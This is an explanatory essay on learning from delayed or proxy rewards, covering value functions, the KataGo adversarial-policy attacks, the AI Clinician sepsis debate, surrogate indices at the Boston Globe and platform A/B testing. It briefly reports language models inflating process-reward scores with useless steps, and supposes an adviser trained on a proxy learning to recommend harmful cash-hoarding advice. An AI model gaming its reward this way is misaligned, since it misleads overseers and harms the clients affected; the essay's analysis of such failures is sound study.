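Zhang argues that such scores are only proxies for a turn's real effect unless researchers check them by restoring the earlier situation and trying the alternative. Records alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an adviser recommends leasing to half its clients and buying to the other half, based on something nobody recorded, and every client makes a profit. The records would look the same whether the leasing clients would all have failed if they had bought, or the buying clients would all have failed if they had leased.

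The company can't return a client to their situation last January and try different advice. It can still use methods that learn from finished records, such as RUDDER or TD learning, but much of the recent progress depends on tasks that a computer can easily repeat.

### When a value estimate changes the goal

A poor value estimate does limited harm if the true reward still arrives, and can do much more if it doesn't.

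The safest use of a learned value function is as a baseline. Many algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to Gₜ − V(Sₜ), the return minus the estimate for that situation. Suppose two equally likely actions lead to returns of 60 and 40. With a baseline of 50, the first gets +10 and the second −10. With a bad baseline of 0, they get +60 and +40. The program now reinforces both actions, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so on average the first still becomes more likely and the second less likely, by the same amount as with a baseline of 50. A bad baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't change which action the program learns to choose.

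Potential-based shaping gives the program extra rewards along the way. The developer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a number for each situation that might come from a value function, and adds a bonus to the reward for every step:

F = γΦ(Sₜ₊₁) − Φ(Sₜ)

Without discounting, moving from a potential of 40 to one of 70 earns 30, and moving back loses 30, so the program gains nothing by going back and forth. The potential at the end of the episode is 0, so the last step subtracts whatever potential the program had reached. The bonuses over the whole episode add up to −Φ(S₀), where S₀ is the starting situation, and no action can change that total. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used this argument in 1999 to prove that the best policy stays the same whatever potential the developer chooses. A bad potential can still slow learning.

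RUDDER's guarantee similarly depends on the correction at the end. Suppose the company trains a RUDDER network on last year's clients, then rewards this year's advice each month by the change in predicted profit. If it updates the policy without ever applying the correction, the policy learns to raise the prediction, whether or not profit rises. An action that leads the network to overestimate profit by £20,000 gets the same reward as one that adds £20,000. The prediction also becomes the target when a company rewards a system using a surrogate index, a statistical prediction of a long-run result.

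TD learning falls between these uses. Its formula subtracts V(Sₜ) as a baseline, but it also adds V(Sₜ₊₁) in place of the later rewards. Errors in V(Sₜ₊₁) can make the policy worse for a while. As long as true outcomes keep coming in, they gradually correct the estimates for the situations the policy reaches.

Language models have already exploited step rewards. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and training usually adds up the scores. According to Zhang, the researchers who developed a method called PURE found that a model can raise this total with safe steps that contribute nothing to the answer. PURE instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, so good scores elsewhere can't make up for an error.

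### The Go program that expected to win

KataGo, a program far stronger than any human at the board game Go, shows how wrong a value function can be after enormous amounts of training. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its developers trained one part of its network on the results of finished games to estimate the probability of winning from any position. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move.

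In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, already enough for superhuman play, the adversary won 97 percent of games. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour for each move.

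The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 percent, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

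KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original type had caused the weakness.

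| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

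All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes few resources. But protection against one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to slightly different rings, although human players find them all about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions where its estimates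 are wrong.

The comparison with a replaced reward is inexact, because KataGo trained on real results and the adversary earned its reward by winning real games. But the adversary's success shows that a value function can be excellent on ordinary positions and still contain large errors, and that a program trained to find those errors can do so. A policy rewarded directly for high estimates has a similar incentive to find such errors, and it can earn its reward without winning.

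### A value function trained on a few hundred outcomes

Suppose a new advisory service has 400 client outcomes, from trying 20 strategies on 20 clients each, and all the strategies are equally good. If profit per client has a standard deviation of £50,000, each strategy's average has a standard error of about £11,000, and the highest of the 20 averages will overstate the true profit by about £21,000 on average. A policy trained on these estimates would choose that strategy and appear to have made a large improvement, but the actual gain would be zero. An effect of £10,000, the largest in the earlier table of sample sizes, would be hard to distinguish from this error.

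More outcomes would reduce this kind of error. With 100,000 clients per strategy, the same calculation gives an overestimate of about £300. Statisticians can also correct for it by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. Neither remedy would have fixed KataGo's problem, because its training games rarely included the positions that mattered. With only a few hundred clients, the company has both kinds of error, because those clients also cover only a small fraction of the situations and advice that a new policy might produce.

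The harm from these errors depends on how extensively the policy searches for them. The programs that attacked KataGo could play as many games as their developers' computers allowed. An adviser that learns only from real clients gets far fewer attempts and may never come across the worst errors in its value function. If the company trains the adviser on simulated clients and scores the results with the value function, the adviser can make millions of attempts before anyone sees a real profit figure. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the new policy close to the old one, so that it mostly gives the kind of advice whose results the value function was trained on.

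It can also retrain the value function as new outcomes arrive, much as KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Nine rounds of attack and defence would take nine years with real clients, but in Go they mostly took computing power, because a few more games are enough to show that an estimate was wrong.

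## Sepsis treatment learned from 90-day survival

Hospitals keep detailed records of treatments and deaths, so a developer can train on outcomes that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones. But the developer can't replay a patient the way KataGo's developers could replay a position. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, an influential early attempt to learn from such records.

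In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, and too much of either can do harm.

### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski and colleagues used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into up to 18 four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results described the patient. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the possible states.

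The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no treatment and four for increasing doses, which gave 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end of the episode and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

Komorowski and colleagues then counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. They used these counts as a simulated intensive care unit and calculated which policy would earn the highest return in it. They ignored any move seen fewer than five times, to keep the policy close to treatments that doctors used.

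The researchers built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of the patients and chose the one whose advantage over the doctors looked most reliable on Boston patients held back from training. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. The data for these admissions didn't include 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead. They estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5. The AI policy would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under the doctors.

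On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8 percent of patients would die, but 16.4 percent actually died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues noted that every attempt to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so it would be remarkable if better doses of two existing treatments could halve the death rate.

### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

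Confounding affects the Boston records much as it affects the marks of children with private tutors: doctors gave more drugs to sicker patients, who were also more likely to die. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death by a fifth for everyone, and doctors give it to 10 percent of moderately ill patients and 90 percent of severely ill ones:

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
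|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moderately ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| 1,000 severely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 368 (37%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The drug helps both groups, but a system given only the bottom row would estimate that it more than doubles the risk of death. Adjusting for recorded severity would correct this, but doctors also respond to things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every such factor. Their paper came out a few months before the AI Clinician's, used the same Boston database, and had three of the AI Clinician's developers among its authors.

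Grouping patients into states can also discard information that the records contain. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original one on only about 26 percent of treatment choices.

They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence of how badly such patients would do.

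### Judging a policy on patients it never treated

Komorowski and colleagues couldn't ethically try out an untested policy on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from records of decisions made under another. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The weight of one patient's record is

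w = π₁(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π₁(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π₁(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)

Here π₀(a|s) is the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, π₁(a|s) is the same probability for the new policy, and T is the number of steps. If doctors give a drug half the time and the new policy always gives it, a patient who got the drug has a weight of 2 for that step and a patient who didn't has a weight of 0. The estimated value of the new policy is the patients' average return, using these weights.

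Because the weight is a product, a single disagreement between the new policy and the doctors reduces it to zero. If the two agree half the time at each of 18 steps, independently, one record in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, will match the policy throughout. The expected number of matches among about 17,000 patients is 0.065, so it would take about 15 databases of that size to expect one match.

Even when many records have some weight, a few of them may dominate the average. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

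n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size of 100 records is 100 if they all have the same weight, but about 4 if one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy, so the effective sample size could be no higher than that. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13, because in a short stay the doctors' actions have fewer chances to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

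To avoid weights of zero, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI policy would take its recommended action 99 percent of the time and one of the others 1 percent of the time. Every record then has a weight above zero, but usually a very small one. In the coin-toss example, the same change would reduce the number of records needed per effective record from 262,144 to about 183,000.

They also divided by the sum of the weights, a method called weighted importance sampling. This keeps the estimate between −100 and +100, whereas some of the unweighted estimates Gottesman and colleagues tried were wrong by many orders of magnitude. But if one surviving patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to +100 and still look reasonable.

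### The critics and the reply

Komorowski and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving either treatment. In most of their 500 models, it scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that the evaluation was flawed. They argued that when a patient died despite good care, the death lowered the doctors' score but barely affected the score of a policy that would have acted differently. A policy could therefore score well by differing from the doctors' decisions in the hardest cases.

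*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply from the AI Clinician's developers, agrees that the no-treatment score was misleading, because only patients healthy enough to need no drugs counted towards it. It denies that the AI policy benefited in the same way, since the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is only a partial answer, because the policy came from the simulated intensive care unit and the weights served mainly to evaluate it afterwards. A bias in the evaluation could therefore inflate the policy's score without making the policy avoid drugs.

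The reply also reported that 2.5 million simulated patients had almost exactly the same death rate as the real ones, about 22.5 percent. This is evidence that the simulation describes outcomes under the doctors' policy well, but the AI Clinician used it to predict outcomes under a different policy.

As a second kind of evidence, the 2018 paper reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI's recommendations had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with their own learned policy, but also with a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the curves relating mortality to the gap between given and recommended doses were indistinguishable across the three policies. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the patients whose doses differed most from any of these policies'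 recommendations were mainly the very sick ones on high doses.

When Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the system, their version recommended no treatment while one patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. The developers replied that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, with one-hour steps, from only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons the data didn't record. The objection about the model is fair, and doctors acting on unrecorded reasons is also an example of the confounding that makes such records hard to learn from.

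The two groups also disagreed about the delayed reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, because vasopressors act within minutes. They also objected that four-hour steps can hide a sudden fall in pressure and the treatment that corrected it, so a system might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The developers conceded that four-hour steps were coarse. But they defended the 90-day reward, citing trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had not improved survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against treating patients to make "the numbers look good".

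Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. Its developers called it a proof of concept that needed testing in clinical trials. Researchers have continued to use its design. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same definition of sepsis patients and a similar grid of 25 actions. But some have lost confidence in the evaluation method. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation on the grounds that it may fail to tell obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

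### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) later applied reinforcement learning to a much narrower decision, when to add a second drug for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may add another such drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the system chose only whether to start vasopressin.

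The researchers trained the system on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The reward combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock. These changes give the system earlier feedback, as Jeter and colleagues had wanted, but they are proxies for survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so starting it can improve two parts of the reward even if it saves no lives.

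Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the resulting rule on another 628 patients from the California hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. Under the rule, 87 percent of patients in the outside hospitals would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31 percent who did. They would also have started it while on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

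This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's because it comes from several separate hospital systems and doesn't rely only on importance weighting over whole records. Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two checks in which a real effect was implausible. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. They found no significant association in either check.

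In other checks, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with a difference of about 46 percent in both agreement with the rule and the risk of death. A doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient could plausibly matter that much. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

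Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that bedside use would first require randomized trials. Such a trial is feasible because, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 percent takes about 3,000 patients, and their outcomes are known within weeks or months. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study.

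Newer results also have not supported the rule's general tendency to start vasopressin earlier. A study of 3,959 patients with septic shock in 13 US hospitals found no benefit from starting the drug earlier, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). The study compared an earlier strategy with a later one, so choosing the timing for each patient might still help. But the rule would have given vasopressin to nearly nine in ten patients, so it is hard to attribute much of its apparent benefit to careful selection.

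## The Boston Globe experiments: predicted revenue in place of observed revenue

The researchers who built the AI Clinician knew which sepsis patients had survived, but doctors had not assigned the treatments at random. In 2018, the Boston Globe could choose at random which digital subscribers got a discount, but it wanted to raise revenue over three years and wouldn't know until 2021 whether the discounts had worked. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) worked with the newspaper to predict that revenue from the first six months of data.

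### Choosing who gets a discount

Subscribers paid $6.93 a week. A discount earns money if it keeps someone who would have cancelled, and loses money on someone who would have paid full price anyway. In August 2018, the newspaper emailed 806 of about 45,000 subscribers to say they would pay $4.99 a week for the next eight weeks, a saving of $15.52. The researchers had trained a model to predict who would cancel, and gave people at higher risk a better chance of getting the discount. Everyone had some chance, but never more than 50 percent.

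Revenue in the first few months is a poor guide to who should get a discount. If ten subscribers get a discount, it might keep one who would otherwise have cancelled four weeks before the six-month mark. The discounts cost $155 and the four extra weeks bring in $28, so after six months the newspaper is about $130 worse off. If that subscriber then pays full price for the rest of the three years, the newspaper ends up about $770 ahead. This is a sign reversal, in which a change that looks harmful in the short run turns out to be beneficial in the long run, or vice versa.

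Yang and colleagues therefore used a surrogate index. Let Y be the long-run outcome, S a set of early measurements called surrogates, and X whatever is known about a person beforehand. The index is

Ỹ = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the average long-run outcome among past people with the same early measurements (S) and background (X). For the Globe, S was each subscriber's revenue in the six months after the offer and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. X included their account history and earlier reading. The researchers fitted the index to records from 2015 to 2018, which already covered three years. The index works much like a value function evaluated six months after the offer.

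To choose a policy, the researchers also had to estimate what each subscriber would have paid under the option they didn't get. A second model predicted the index from a subscriber's background and offer. The researchers corrected its predictions using its errors on the offers people had received, with the same kind of importance weights as in the sepsis studies. The weights were easier to handle here because each subscriber involved only one decision, which avoided a long product of probabilities, and the researchers had set the probabilities themselves. Some weights were still large, because more than 80 percent of subscribers had less than a 2 percent chance of a discount, and anyone in that group who got one could count for more than 50 people.

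The resulting policy would give the discount to 21 percent of subscribers. It would raise three-year revenue, as estimated by the index, by $40 per subscriber compared with offering no discounts (95 percent confidence interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total. The policy favours newer subscribers and people who read a moderate number of sports articles. It also selects some subscribers with a very low predicted risk of cancelling, whom a newspaper would miss if it targeted only the people most likely to leave.

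In July 2019, the newspaper ran a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers. It tried six offers: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card, and discounts to $5.99 for four weeks or to $5.99, $4.99 or $3.99 for eight weeks. The newspaper used the policy from the first experiment, with some added randomness, to choose who would get an offer, then picked which offer each of them got at random. In all, 5,688 subscribers got an offer.

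Yang and colleagues then used the new data to train a policy to choose among all six offers. The policy would send nothing to 23 percent of subscribers, only the thank-you email to 25 percent, and one of the two smallest discounts to almost everyone else. They estimated a gain of $30 per subscriber over three years (95 percent confidence interval $12 to $50), or $2.8 million in total.

The two totals add up to the study's headline figure of $4 to $5 million over three years. Both are predicted rather than observed revenue, based on what would have happened if the newspaper had applied the finished policy to everyone in each experiment. In the first experiment, fewer than 2 percent of subscribers actually got a discount.

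### The check against 18 months of revenue

By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of real revenue from the first experiment, so they repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the goal. They trained one policy on the index's predictions, one on the real 18-month revenue, and several on only the revenue from the first one to six months. They judged every policy by the real revenue of subscribers they had held back from training.

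The policies trained on short-term revenue did not do detectably better than offering no discounts. Policies trained on the index did better, as long as the index used at least two months of data. After one month, the eight-week discount was still running, so nobody had needed to decide yet whether to stay at full price. The policy trained on the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than the policy trained on real revenue, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72 percent of subscribers.

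Early revenue was useful for predicting later revenue. Targeting discounts with an index that had early revenue as its only surrogate also beat offering no discounts. The short-term policies probably failed because they treated the cost of the discount as a loss and gave no credit for a subscriber who was still paying in month six. Choosing the right subscribers also mattered a great deal, since the estimated effects on revenue for those who got the discount in the first experiment were still mostly negative after 18 months.

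The check had limited statistical power. The researchers tested the policies on a fifth of the subscribers, which would include only about 160 of the 806 people with discounts. Their simulations before the experiment had shown that it could reliably detect the discount's effect only if the discount cut cancellations by more than 20 percent. The estimated cut was 28 percent, but a difference between two policies that mostly agree is harder to detect. A loss of $24 per subscriber is just inside the confidence interval and would come to more than $1 million across the 45,000 subscribers. The check therefore shows that the index was useful, but it could have missed a substantial loss.

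Revenue over 18 months was also easier to predict than revenue over three years. The researchers already knew the revenue from the first six months, which make up a third of the 18-month period but only a sixth of three years. The three-year period also extended into the Covid-19 pandemic, for which records from 2015 to 2018 offered little guidance.

### The three conditions

Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed the surrogate index and first circulated the method in 2019. *The Surrogate Index* (2025) proves that a treatment's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the long-run outcome if three conditions hold.

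The first condition is random assignment, at least among people with the same recorded background. It ensures that the treatment caused any difference in the early measurements. The Globe experiments met this condition by design.

The second is surrogacy, which requires that once we know someone's early measurements and background, also knowing whether they got the treatment doesn't help us predict their long-run outcome. This is called Prentice's criterion, after the statistician Ross Prentice. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) quotes his 1989 definition, under which a test for an effect on the surrogate should be equivalent to a test for an effect on the true outcome. At the Globe, surrogacy would fail if people who got discounts came to expect more of them and cancelled in the second year when none came. Their reading and payments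 in the first six months could still look normal.

The third condition, comparability, requires early measurements to predict the long-run outcome the same way in the experiment as in the historical records. A large price rise between the two periods or a change in how the website counts an article as read could violate this condition.

The last two conditions are impossible to test while the long-run outcome is missing, because only the experiment records who got the treatment and only the historical data record the final outcome.

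An example shows how the index can get the sign of an effect wrong. A newspaper starts sending daily news alerts to a random half of its subscribers. After six months, it sorts all subscribers into regular and occasional readers. In its historical records, regular readers brought in $300 each over three years and occasional readers $100.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular readers | 50%, worth $300 each | 60%, worth $260 each |
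| Occasional readers | 50%, worth $100 each | 40%, worth $90 each |
| True average | $200 | $192 |
| Average by the index | $200 | $220 |

The alerts turn some occasional readers into regular ones, so the index shows a gain of $20 per subscriber. But the alerts also annoy people, and more of them cancel in the second year, so the true effect is a loss of $8. Surrogacy fails because a regular reader who gets alerts is worth $40 less than one who doesn't.

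Yang and colleagues showed that choosing a policy requires weaker assumptions than estimating an effect. If the index estimates a discount's benefit at $30 for some type of subscriber and the true benefit is $10, the newspaper still makes the right choice. It loses money only where the index gets the sign wrong. Correct signs are therefore enough to decide who gets a discount, but not to support the figure of $4 to $5 million, which also depends on the size of the effects.

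### Nine years of employment from 18 months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-run results were already known. In the late 1980s, a California programme called GAIN helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, where staff urged people to take any job they could get, a randomised trial compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

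The effect was large at first and then faded. Anyone who took the average effect over the first six quarters as the long-run effect would have put it at 11.7 points, nearly twice the truth. Athey and colleagues instead fitted an index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using any information on who had been in the programme there. The index predicted nine-year employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They then applied it to Riverside:

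| Quarters of early data | Early effect taken as the long-run effect | Effect by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of a result that took nine years to measure. Its standard error was also 35 percent smaller, because the index leaves out changes in later employment that the early measurements don't predict. Without the index, the trial would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to get the same precision. An index can therefore ease two of the difficulties with delayed rewards, the wait and the noise, if its conditions hold.

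Athey and colleagues had the data to test the surrogacy and comparability conditions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, since nine-year employment in Riverside was about 1 point lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and early record, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still close to the measured effect. Most of its precision came from assuming the conditions held. When the researchers dropped surrogacy and kept the other conditions, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4.

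The choice of six quarters also benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 1990 with three quarters of data would have estimated 4.2 points and could not have known that this was a third too low. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against observed long-run results, so that people evaluating a new job-training programme could use surrogates that had worked for earlier ones.

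### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and people with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress these beats. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, regulators approved one of these drugs because it suppressed the beats, before anyone had shown that it saved lives.

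The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour. If the drugs could suppress a patient's extra beats, the organisers randomly assigned that patient to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The organisers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

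An index fitted to earlier heart patients would have favoured the drugs for nearly everyone in the trial, because the drugs reduced extra beats and past patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets the formal criteria statisticians had proposed until then.

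*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested for judging the danger. One is whether the treatment might cause harm without acting through the surrogate. CAST strongly suggests that its drugs did, since patients taking them were 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

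Another question is whether confounding might explain the link between surrogate and outcome. A badly damaged heart could cause both extra beats and death, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. Getting busy people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so an index based on viewing will overestimate how many of them stay.

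VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. A new feature might lead loyal customers to watch ten more hours a month and wavering customers to watch two fewer. If the groups are the same size, average viewing rises, but retention falls because the loyal customers would have stayed anyway and some of the wavering ones leave.

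Researchers have developed partial remedies. A company that has run many randomised experiments can compare how much each one changed viewing with how much it changed cancellations. Because people were assigned to groups at random, free time can't explain the pattern across experiments. Bibaut and colleagues developed a way to do this when each experiment has only a small effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) instead uses extra measurements, such as test scores from before a training programme, to stand in for abilities that nobody recorded. Its estimates came close to the experimental results of Job Corps, an American training programme for young people, in cases where the standard index was biased. But the method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, an assumption that CAST calls into question.

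### Seven options and two rounds

The Globe's surrogates had an advantage over the one in CAST because they included part of the outcome itself. Six months of subscription payments are part of three-year revenue, just as six quarters of employment are part of employment over nine years. Extra heartbeats are not part of survival, so the drugs in CAST could reduce them while lowering survival from the start. A surrogate that includes part of the outcome can still mislead, as the early effect in Riverside did.

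The newspaper's experiments also left little room to exploit errors in the index. People wrote every offer, and in the second experiment the system could only choose one of six offers or no offer for each subscriber. The newspaper ran just two rounds, and the check against real revenue covered a single discount in the first. Yang and colleagues warn that the results may not apply even to similar subscription businesses, especially if they use very different kinds of offers.

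Athey and colleagues describe how a surrogate can stop predicting sales when the treatments change. Among informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait gets clicks without creating interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would expose much of the clickbait, because people who aren't interested soon leave. But an advertiser who used an index of both to choose among thousands of advertisements might still end up with ones that keep people on the page without selling anything.

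The company with the small-business adviser would face a stronger form of this problem, because its adviser writes its own advice and so has far more than seven options. If the company predicted annual profit from sales and cash after three months, it could fit twelve rounds into three years instead of three rounds. Among past clients, those with plenty of cash after three months mostly had it because business was good. An adviser trained on that prediction could raise the same cash figure by telling clients to put off repairs and pay their suppliers late. The company would see the harm from such advice only in the clients' full-year profits, so it would need to keep collecting those for at least a random sample of clients.

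## Online platforms: short tests for effects that take months

The Boston Globe ran two experiments in a year and could study each one closely, but large online platforms run thousands. The results these platforms care about most arrive long after they have to decide whether to keep a change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms handle this, drawing on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In the paper's typical example, a platform changes the algorithm that ranks posts or videos and wants to know how this will affect the number of daily users in six months, but has only seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to judge by.

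### Why platforms decide within weeks

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 A/B tests a year. In each test, a random group of users gets a changed version of the product while another group keeps the current one. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. Practitioners from 13 organisations reported in a 2019 paper that most tests in the industry ran for two weeks or less.

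The workshop participants agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, and that they can't run ordinary tests for that long. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year. If each lasts two weeks, about 1,000 are under way at any time, but if each lasted a year, all 25,000 would be. Engineers would have to keep the old and new versions of every feature being tested working, and the tests would compete for users. Long tests would also give teams fewer chances to build on earlier results, whereas a team that gets each result in two weeks can do so 26 times a year.

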